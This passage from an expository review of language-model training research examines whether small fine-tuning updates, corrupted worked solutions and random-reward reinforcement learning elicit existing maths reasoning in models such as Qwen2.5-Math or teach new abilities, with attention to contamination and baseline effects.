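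Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the update smaller still. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, and added to each weight matrix a mixture of fixed patterns built from the matrix itself and from random numbers. Training could change only the 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, that set the mixture's proportions. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Their explanation is that supervised training makes the model absorb every detail of the example text, relevant or not, whereas a reward carries less information but nearly all of it concerns the task.

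A 26-byte update cannot hold the answers to 7,500 problems, so the model did not memorise them during this training. Its pretraining data may still have included similar problems, a possibility that Morris and colleagues raise for the Qwen models.

Some of the gain could also come from changes in output format. In a separate comparison with a different set-up, the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers at 91.8%, a much smaller gain. On the harder MATH500 problems, training the 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trainable. Thirteen numbers are too few to encode a long procedure that the weights lack. They might be enough to make the model use a method more often, or to connect steps it could already perform.

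Another way of counting bits is aimed directly at the difference between elicitation and teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how many bits each correct answer in the training data costs the model just before it trains on that answer. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

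EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test.

Here ℓ is the model's loss, in bits, on the answer yᵢ to question xᵢ after training on the first i − 1 examples, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones. Suppose the loss is two bits on each of the first 100 of 1,000 answers and half a bit on each of the other 900, and the finished model's average loss on new answers is also half a bit. The result is 200 + 450 − 500 = 150 bits. If the training answers are random, the expected result is about zero, because nothing the model memorises helps with new questions.

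On this account, a single example can matter a great deal. "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example can show which kind the task requires. The model's score may then jump even though its arithmetic has not changed. An unfamiliar layout also adds bits at the start of training, before the model has learned it. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer, so that learning the format isn't counted as learning the task.

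*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models, on tasks from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multistep reasoning. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to reach much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model had already learned about the task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the number of trained weights. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

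These experiments are fairly good evidence that fine-tuning that adds very little information elicits an ability the model already had, but they don't support calling the change one of style. When a short prompt gets a model to work through a problem in steps, the model reaches its answer by a different computation, even if it could have done so all along. The experiments with erased traces showed that the answer can depend heavily on those steps.

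There is also no obvious number of bits at which a change stops being superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether 1,000 bits for 90% accuracy would count as superficial, find no principled answer, and report the whole trade-off between program length and performance instead. They also can't measure the information a model holds about a task, because that would require finding the shortest program that works without any model. The lengths they report are upper bounds. A short program therefore proves that the model needed little help, but a long one doesn't prove that training added new inference, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.

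## Training on worked solutions with the content removed

Counting bits measures how much fine-tuning has to add to a model, but not what the added information is about. Researchers can test this more directly by editing the training examples. They keep the form of the worked solutions, damage the content, and compare a model trained on the damaged set with one trained on the intact set. The share of the gain that survives is

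(damaged − base) / (intact − base),

where each term is a test score. If intact solutions raise a score from 50% to 75% and solutions with wrong answers raise it to 70%, then 80% of the gain has survived. The model did not need correct answers in its examples for that part. A small share is harder to interpret, because damaged examples can also teach errors that cancel out a real gain.

### Ten examples, damaged in several ways

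Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. For each of five maths tests, they trained the model on ten similar problems with worked solutions written by its chat version, going through them 20 times. They then damaged the solutions in different ways and trained a fresh copy of the base model on each version. The table gives the average score over the five tests.

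| Training examples | Average score (%) | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 | – |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 | 100% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 | 94% |
| Steps in disrupted order | 52.4 | 56% |
| Garbled text | 51.6 | 53% |
| Working that does not match the answer | 46.7 | 34% |
| Answers only | 8.3 | none |

Training on solutions with wrong answers barely lowered the model's scores. The choice of examples also had little effect. Across five random sets of ten correct solutions, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 points, depending on the test.

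Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from imitating a format, by which they mean the whole step-by-step layout of a solution, including the box around the answer. The last row of the table gives the result of training on examples with only answers. The model learned to use the box, but it also learned to answer at once, and its score collapsed. The useful part of the format therefore included writing out the working.

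Some of the results behind the averages are odd. Solutions with disrupted steps raised the score on school maths from 59.4% to 83.6% but did not change the score on a college-level test. Mismatched solutions more than doubled the college-level score but lowered the score on MATH500. The baseline is also uncertain. A second comparison in the paper lists the untrained model at 37.5% on the college-level test, instead of 21.6%, and low baselines are a known problem with Qwen models (see the next section). If the marking program missed some of the base model's correct answers, part of each gain in the table may come from better presentation.

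The same ten correct examples did much less for other models. On a slightly wider set of tests, they raised Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6% to 11.2% and DeepSeek-Math-7B only from 9.9% to 10.2%, although the finished chat versions of both models score close to 40%. One would expect this if the examples elicit an ability that Qwen2.5-Math already had in usable form. But DeepSeek-Math's score changed by less than a tenth of a point on four of the six tests, so the training may have been too light to affect that model.

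### Wrong answers after sound working

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, studied about 17,000 successful traces from R1 and identified four kinds of phrase that mark a change of direction: "Wait" for a noticed error, "Let me check" for a test, "What if" for a new approach, and "Now I see how" for a synthesis. They then told GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to write solutions with such phrases and with explicit stages of exploring and verifying, and kept those that ended in the right answer. They trained three chat models on about 18,000 of R1's traces or on the same number of GPT-4o's imitations. One further training set used imitations that ended in wrong answers, though these may still be mostly right, and another used examples with no trace. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, in per cent.

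| Model | Before | R1's traces | GPT-4o's imitations | Imitations with wrong answers | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |

The imitations worked nearly as well as the originals for the two smaller models. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model trained on the imitations scored 46.7%, while GPT-4o scored 16.7% with the same instructions. That gap of nine problems out of 30 is hard to explain if the Qwen model was learning its mathematics from GPT-4o. It more likely had the mathematics already and learned to spend longer on a problem.

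Lippmann and Yang produced the wrong answers by having another model replace only the final answer with a similar one, such as 9.11 instead of 9.9. They acknowledge that the working stayed sound, and they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. Their definition of style also includes how often a trace backtracks, which can be part of the reasoning itself.

These traces kept 41–52% of the gain on MATH500, far less than the 94% that Yang and colleagues found. This may be because a swapped answer contradicts the working above it, so the model learns to disregard its own working. The mismatched solutions in the Qwen2.5-Math experiment had a similar fault and did worse than any other set that included steps.

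A model's own errors do not have this problem, because the wrong answer usually follows from the wrong step. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 model attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained several Qwen and Llama models on either the correct or the incorrect solutions. The models trained on incorrect solutions kept 94.7% of the gain on maths tests, and the two groups usually differed by about a point on tests of science, programming and general knowledge. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the incorrect solutions must come disproportionately from harder problems, which may make better practice.

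Yu and colleagues also tested the models on the problems they had trained on. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved 13.1% of these before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions and 34.6% after training on incorrect ones. A model that had memorised the incorrect solutions would have repeated their wrong answers, so the last result is strong evidence against recall.

The studies agree on much of the evidence but use different names for the surviving part. Yang and colleagues call it format, Lippmann and Yang call it style, and Yu and colleagues call it reasoning behaviour, meaning habits such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation. The test can't show which name is right because it keeps the layout and the habits together and changes only whether the content is correct.

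### Valid steps and familiar wording

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, in which the content still matters. They suggest that training on wrong solutions helps because many of the steps are valid, and because a language model learns more easily from another model's text than from text written by people.

To check the first idea, they read ten solutions with wrong answers from each of two models. Six from one model and seven from the other had only minor problems, while some solutions with right answers were badly flawed. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if English and at least one maths course are compulsory. One solution counted the same combinations repeatedly but still reached the correct total of 9. Another split the problem into the right three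 cases but reached 15 because it took the number of ways to choose two courses from three as 6 instead of 3. A filter that checks only the answer would keep the first solution and discard the second, even though a model could learn more from the second.

A test of the second idea used a larger model to paraphrase human-written solutions without changing the mathematics. Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, scored 20% on MATH500 after training on the paraphrases and 17% after training on the originals. A version with 9 billion weights scored 37% with the paraphrases and 30% with the originals. The 3-point difference could be chance, since it amounts to about 15 problems out of 500 and each figure is the best score during a training run. The paraphrases were also only slightly easier for the model to predict than the originals. The Qwen2.5-Math experiments provide some independent support,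 because training on ten correct solutions from R1, a much stronger model with a very different way of writing, left Qwen2.5-Math slightly below its starting score.

Familiar wording is not enough to improve accuracy, however. Chandra and colleagues asked a model for completely flawed solutions. One answers a simple question about lemons and lemonade by multiplying the ratio by the square root of the number of lemons. Before training, Gemma-2-2B predicted these solutions about as well as good ones from the same source. Yet training on them lowered its MATH500 score from 12% to 8%, while training on solutions with right answers raised it to 23% and training on ordinary wrong ones raised it to 19%. When the researchers mixed flawed solutions into the good ones, accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share grew.

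Damaged content can also retain more information than it seems to. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces and replaced different proportions of the digits with random ones. The model's average score on four maths tests was 54.2% before training and 66.3% after training on intact traces. It was 62.0% with 70% of the digits replaced, but fell to 2.7% when all of them were replaced.

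A short calculation helps explain the sudden collapse. If a program replaces 70% of digits with a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model can still learn the right digit because it is about five times as common as any other. When the program replaces every digit, the right one is no more common than the rest, and the model learns to write numbers at random.

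Li and colleagues also shuffled, deleted or inserted whole steps while leaving the sentences intact. Shuffling all the steps removed most of the gain, and deleting or replacing them all lowered the model's score below where it started. With two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used phrases such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but was no more accurate. This is good evidence that the look of a reasoning trace is not enough to improve accuracy.

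### Where correct content makes a difference

Content matters more when a model can barely do the task before training. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 86 − 50 + 63 − 42 = 57. Chandra and colleagues trained three small models on solutions that reached the target and, separately, on solutions that followed the rules but missed it. The models scored 34–38% after training on the correct solutions and 16–21% after training on the incorrect ones.

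All three models scored zero on plain Countdown prompts, but this was partly a format problem, since adding four examples to the prompt raised their scores to between 6% and 16%. Measured from those higher scores, training on failed solutions produced only about a quarter to a third of the gain from training on correct ones. The whole task in Countdown is to search for the right combination, and a failed solution does not show a search that works. On school maths, by contrast, Gemma-2-2B reached 40% after training on wrong solutions and 38% after training on right ones.

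These experiments therefore show that certain gains did not depend on correct content, but not that models never learn from content. Raghavendra and colleagues found that reasoning errors kept falling long after a model had learned the format, and the Countdown results are consistent with that.

A correct solution can also be a poor training example. When a model cannot solve a problem, developers often show it the answer and ask for the working. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models (2026)* found that models trained on such working did worse than models trained on solutions written without sight of the answer, even though every solution in both sets was correct. A model shown the answer can skip steps needed to reach it, so its working may be a poor guide for a student model that is not given the answer.

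### Eight false sums before reinforcement learning

The experiments so far stop after supervised fine-tuning, but developers often follow it with reinforcement learning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested whether the damage lasts through that stage. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with about one billion weights, and GSM8K's school maths problems.

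The researchers began with 601 wrong solutions from a trial run and sorted the mistakes by hand into six types, such as miscalculations, invented numbers and missing steps. A program then put one mistake into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. For example, one correct solution has the steps 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. If the program replaces the 6 with 8, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, the results become 16 and 24.

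The researchers varied the type of mistake (six types), whether it came in the first or last equation, the share of damaged examples (10% to 100% in ten steps), and whether the working, the answer or both were wrong. This gave 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 360 damaged training sets, plus one intact set. Each of the 361 fine-tuned models then went through the same reinforcement learning with GRPO, a form of RLVR that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem.

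With supervised fine-tuning alone, accuracy fell from 43.6% after training on the intact set to an average of 13.8% after training on fully damaged sets. Sets with correct working and a wrong answer did the most harm, which again suggests that a mismatch is worse than an error that runs through the whole solution. The loss is much larger than the one Yu and colleagues found. GSM8K solutions have only a few steps, so a planted mistake can spoil most of a solution, while a longer solution leaves more valid steps to learn from.

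Reinforcement learning removed almost all of the difference. Accuracy rose to about 60% at every level of damage, and the worst set ended only 1.8 points below the intact one. However, the reward used the correct answers to all 7,473 training problems, so this stage reintroduced correct content. The experiment shows that the model needed correct answers to practise against but did not need correct working in its examples.

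Misra and colleagues then cut the examples down to three-line sums laid out like a GSM8K solution. Some sums were correct, and others were false, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The table shows accuracy after the same reinforcement learning.

| Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7 |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9 |
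| Eight false sums | 69.3 |

The gap between the two sets of eight is probably luck, so it doesn't show that false sums teach better than true ones. With larger sets, correct sums also led to scores well above 60.9%, and false sums never ended more than about a point behind them. The advantage of short sums over full solutions is more consistent. Misra and colleagues suspect that long training on one kind of solution limits how much the model can explore during reinforcement learning.

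They conclude that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, while reinforcement learning discovers function, meaning reasoning that works. As evidence, they report almost no correlation between a model's accuracy after fine-tuning and its accuracy after reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence by itself, because nearly all the GSM8K-trained models finished within two points of each other, so there was little variation to predict.

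Much of what reinforcement learning added could be elicitation, so "discovers" may also be too strong a word. The scores above are pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. With 32 attempts, the model that had gone straight to reinforcement learning solved 80.1% of the problems, and the others were less than ten points ahead. That model could evidently find most of the solutions, but not reliably. Before any of this training, OLMo-2-1B solved 22% of the problems on a single attempt.

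The scoring method could also explain some of the gap. The program accepted an answer only if it came after four hash signs in an exact format, and the model without fine-tuning formatted its solutions badly. Training on eight sums of any kind would teach the model where to put the answer. Misra and colleagues note that they tested only one small model and one dataset, and that larger models may need even less help with form.

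### Form that may do some of the computing

None of these experiments shows that form has no effect on how a model reaches an answer. A model that learns to write more steps makes more passes through the network before it answers, and this can change its computation even if the examples it learned from were full of errors.

A test on mazes separates form from content more completely. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, so the models had no earlier ability for training to elicit. One model was trained only on mazes and correct paths. For a second, each path was preceded by a log of the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took in that maze. A third was trained on the same kind of data, but with logs from other mazes.

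The first model found a valid path in 10.0% of new mazes, the second in 79.9% and the third in 83.3%. After reinforcement learning, the second reached 89.6% and the third 99.5%. The third model kept the whole gain over the first even though its logs had nothing to do with the maze it was solving and none was a valid search of it.

Elicitation can't explain this result. The extra passes might have let the model work out the path internally, or the logs might have made training easier in some other way. A log that isn't a valid record of A* could also carry useful information in a form the checker did not recognise. Consistency seems to matter, since accuracy initially fell when only some of the logs were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Mazes are very different from mathematics in ordinary language, though the paper reports largely consistent results for a pretrained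 Qwen3 model on the same task.

In ordinary reasoning traces, extra length alone seems to help little. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) compared longer and shorter attempts that followed the same plan, within each of 25 models. For the independently trained reasoning models, the extra text made practically no difference. Where longer attempts did better, the extra text tended to contain checks.

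Text that helps one model can also fail to help another. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought (2026)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 does better on arithmetic problems when it first writes meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights on this filler and the answers that followed. The fine-tuned model learned to write the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate when it left the filler out.

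## Qwen2.5-Math and the random-reward experiments

RLVR has no worked solutions to corrupt, so researchers who want to remove correct content from it have to corrupt the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model from the ten-example experiments. In its best-known run, a program ignored the model's answers and gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The model's score on MATH500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the program rewarded correct answers.

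The team tried five rewards, each for 300 training steps. Every gain in the table starts from a score of 49.4%.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
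| Format | Any answer in a typeset box | 13.8 |

Random rewards eventually raised the score by roughly 15 to 20 points at every nonzero probability tested, from 0.1% to 70%. At a probability of zero, the score didn't change because the training treated every attempt alike.

Random rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and some of these models got worse. Qwen's gains also shrank on new problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, true rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

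A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught Qwen a new procedure. Researchers have since argued about whether the training strengthened a useful habit, helped the model recall memorised answers, or only raised its score to what a better prompt would have produced.

### How random rewards can strengthen a habit

A coin toss mostly rewards right answers when most of Qwen's attempts are right, but this doesn't explain the result, because the team used GRPO, which scores attempts relative to one another. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, a coin toss rewards about six right ones and two wrong ones, and penalises about as many of each, so the effects cancel out on average.

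Shao and colleagues suggested that a safety rule in GRPO, called clipping, upsets this balance. The model writes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights several times using the same batch. For each token it tracks the ratio r of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and it tries to increase

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

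A is the attempt's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. These experiments use ε = 0.2, so a reward stops raising a token's probability once the token is 20% more likely than before, and a penalty stops lowering it once the token is 20% less likely.

Between the two limits, random rewards and penalties still cancel out on average. Above the upper limit, only penalties take effect, which lowers the token's probability, and below the lower limit, only rewards take effect, which raises it. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this token never gets the downward correction but sometimes gets the upward one. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which it can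 easily cross. On balance, the rule raises the probability of tokens that are already likely and restrains increases for unlikely ones.

This would help a model only if its most common habits were also its best ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an unusual habit of writing Python code as part of its working. It did this in 65% of its responses to MATH500, although it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, wrote 10.816653826391969 as the program's output, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. Its responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Random-reward training raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

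Easier problems might lend themselves to code, so the team also tested the effect of forcing models to use it. When every response had to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained Qwen model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code by itself, from 36.8% to 15.2%. OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned OLMo model, already used code in 98% of its responses and did worse on those than on the rest, so using code more often would not help it.

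Switching from prose to code changes the model's intermediate steps as well as its style. Qwen already wrote code in most of its responses, so the gain from writing it more often comes from eliciting an existing ability.

Code explains only part of the result. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of Qwen's improvement came from questions on which it switched from prose to code. The team also trained models while withholding rewards from any response containing "python". The format reward then stopped helping, but the incorrect reward raised the MATH500 score as much as before. A reward for avoiding repetition also helped. With true rewards, the use of code rose and then fell as the model's prose solutions improved, which suggests that true rewards did more than encourage code.

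Shao and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by switching clipping off in two ways. In some runs they deleted the clipping rule, and in others they made only one adjustment per batch, so that no ratio had moved before the adjustment. On average the gain disappeared. However, the runs with one adjustment per batch made only an eighth as many adjustments in total, and the runs without the rule varied widely, with some reaching high scores. They therefore left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper. In a revised version from February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and say that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

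### What the untrained model could already score

The gain of 21.4 points also depends on the starting score of 49.4% being accurate. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on random rewards. Most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the developers' own reports or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was below the score those other sources gave for the same model before training.

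The prompt alone can make a large difference to a model's score. *Spurious Rewards* reports that a prompt containing a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training. The table compares this prompt with four others, using figures from Shao and colleagues. An answer is readable if the marking program can find it.

| Prompt | MATH500 score (%) | Readable answers (%) |
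|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Instructions from a standardised evaluation | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Instructions from another training project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Lorem ipsum | 68.8 | 84.1 |

Random-reward training raised the model's score to 70.8%, only two points above its score with the lorem ipsum prompt. A likely explanation is that the default prompt suits the base model badly, and many changes can move the model away from whatever it does under that prompt. Lorem ipsum produced about five points more readable answers than the default prompt but 19.4 points more correct ones, so readability can't explain most of the improvement. Other irrelevant prompts did not always help, so the improvement doesn't come from irrelevant text in general.

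Training still helped, at least with true rewards. Three of the prompts the team used in training led to similar final scores despite different starting scores. With the default prompt, true rewards raised the model's score to 78.5%. Measured from 63.2% instead of 49.4%, the gain would be about 15 points rather than 29, and the random-reward gain would shrink to less than 8 points.

Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without rerunning the models, so their figures don't show how much the trained models would also gain from a better set-up. For a fair baseline, researchers should test both models under the same conditions, each with a prompt that suits it. They should use the recommended sampling settings, set the same limit on response length, and accept any clearly stated answer. If the base model ignores the requested format, a few examples in the prompt may fix that. If these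 steps alone give the base model the whole gain, training may have made the model more convenient to use, but the gain is not evidence of new reasoning.

The scores also need to be precise enough to compare. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, most of all on small competition sets such as AIME, where one question is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

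They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of this size. By that standard, the reported gains from further reinforcement learning on a small distilled model fell within the variation of the starting model's own scores. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math base models produced larger gains, but the resulting models often scored below Alibaba's own fine-tuned versions.

The 21.4-point gain on MATH500 is too large to be explained by chance error, which is only about two points for a single score on 500 questions. Chance error does make the small changes on AIME 2025 hard to interpret, since even 4.5 points is less than one and a half questions. Repeating the test also doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

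### Whether Qwen had seen the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test problems. They gave each model only the beginning of a problem and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. They cut one question off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

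A model can't work out the exact wording of a question by doing mathematics, so this is a good test for contamination. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
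| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. The older tests had clearly leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, and Qwen's random-reward gains were largest on those tests.

This doesn't prove that Qwen recalled the answers, because a model that has memorised a question can complete its text and then work out the answer. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. Contamination also can't be the whole explanation, because the model had memorised the same material before the reinforcement learning and scored only 49.4%.

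Wu and colleagues also used clipping to explain why training helped Qwen retrieve memorised solutions. If Qwen has memorised a solution, it gives most of the solution's tokens a high probability, and clipping tends to strengthen them. On this account, Qwen mainly had to learn the answer format before it could retrieve the answers. On new problems, a typical token might have a probability of 0.5, with limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Both limits can be reached, so clipping would have little net effect.

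They then built a test that nobody could have leaked. A program generated arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One expression with five steps is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which equals about 8,586.0004. Models rarely get every decimal place of such a number right, so the true reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

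where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. An answer of 8,586.5 would earn about 0.75.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. With true rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Performance collapsed when the team rewarded every answer in proportion to how wrong it was.

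Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, caused the gains on MATH500. But their new test differs from MATH500 in more than contamination. It uses long decimal arithmetic, which offers little choice of method, so a habit such as setting out a problem as code may not help much. The true reward also gave partial credit, while the random one was all or nothing. The experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general, but it doesn't show whether the gains on MATH500 came from memorised answers or from habits that suit school problems.

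### Looking for stored answers inside the network

If random rewards release stored answers, the network's internal computation should contain some trace of this. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for it in a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. One of their main methods was patching, which copies activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text) from one model into another.

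The researchers run the trained model on a question and record the activations at one point in one layer. They then run the base model on the same question, replace its activations at that point with the recorded ones (a method called patching), and let the remaining layers continue. If the base model now gives the right answer, the copied activations were enough to cause the change. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers contain such information. Patching can show cause and effect because it changes the activations instead of only correlating them with answers.

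Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and often stores knowledge. Patching the feed-forward parts restored much more accuracy than patching attention. The effect was strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The same procedure had almost no effect in Llama. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal. Patching alone doesn't single out those three layers, because patching earlier ones also restored accuracy. The team therefore relied on several other measurements too.

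One of these analyses compared which token each layer promoted in two attempts at the same MATH500 question. One attempt ended in the right answer, 4, and the other in 3. Layers 23 to 25 promoted the 4 in both attempts, but the signal in layer 19 was weaker in the failed attempt. This fits the idea that the model has stored the answer and needs a trigger to produce it, though it is a single example.

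The team next replaced the feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model with those of the base model. On MATH500 questions they classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. On similar questions from MinervaMath, a set of university-level science problems, it fell from 88% to 72%. Resetting layers 21 and 22 instead lowered accuracy by 6 and 10 points. Accuracy on questions the team classed as stable barely changed, and on LiveMathBench it stayed at 70% whichever layers they reset.

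They could also increase or reduce the effect. In each layer, they picked the ten feed-forward neurons that were most active and most closely tied to the tokens of the correct answer. Weakening those in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated sets by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Strengthening them had no consistent effect on the clean test. This favours some link with contamination, since strengthening neurons chosen for promoting the right answer might otherwise be expected to help on any test.

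It is less clear how much of the gain this link explains. The team classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition also covers questions the model solved because it wrote more code or learned the answer format. MinervaMath is especially doubtful because Qwen had completed only 0.4% of the benchmark's problems when given the first 60% of each. The base model also scored 78% on the supposedly leaked MATH500 questions, so many of them may be in that group by chance.

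In a more selective test, the team trained a detector to recognise signs of leakage in layer 19 and weakened the relevant neurons only on questions where the detector found such signs. It flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH500 questions and none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. After the intervention, 19 of the 128 answers became wrong, which is direct evidence that some gains depended on this part of the network. The other 109 may rely on memories stored elsewhere, or on no stored answers at all.

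On LiveMathBench, where none of the tests found contamination, the trained models still improved slightly. They improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to training that drew out abilities the models already had. If correct rewards had taught a new method, one would expect models trained with them to improve on at least some questions that models trained with random rewards did not.

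### Gains without clipping and outside Qwen

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged the role of clipping in both the habit and recall explanations. They repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. By their calculation, the ordinary part of each adjustment was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

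The size of the correction doesn't show whether it affects training. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a different direction each time and averages out to zero, whereas a small bias in one direction can add up over hundreds of steps. Their training runs are stronger evidence. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of Shao and colleagues' average result. Runs without clipping varied a lot in both studies, so a few more of them could change either average.

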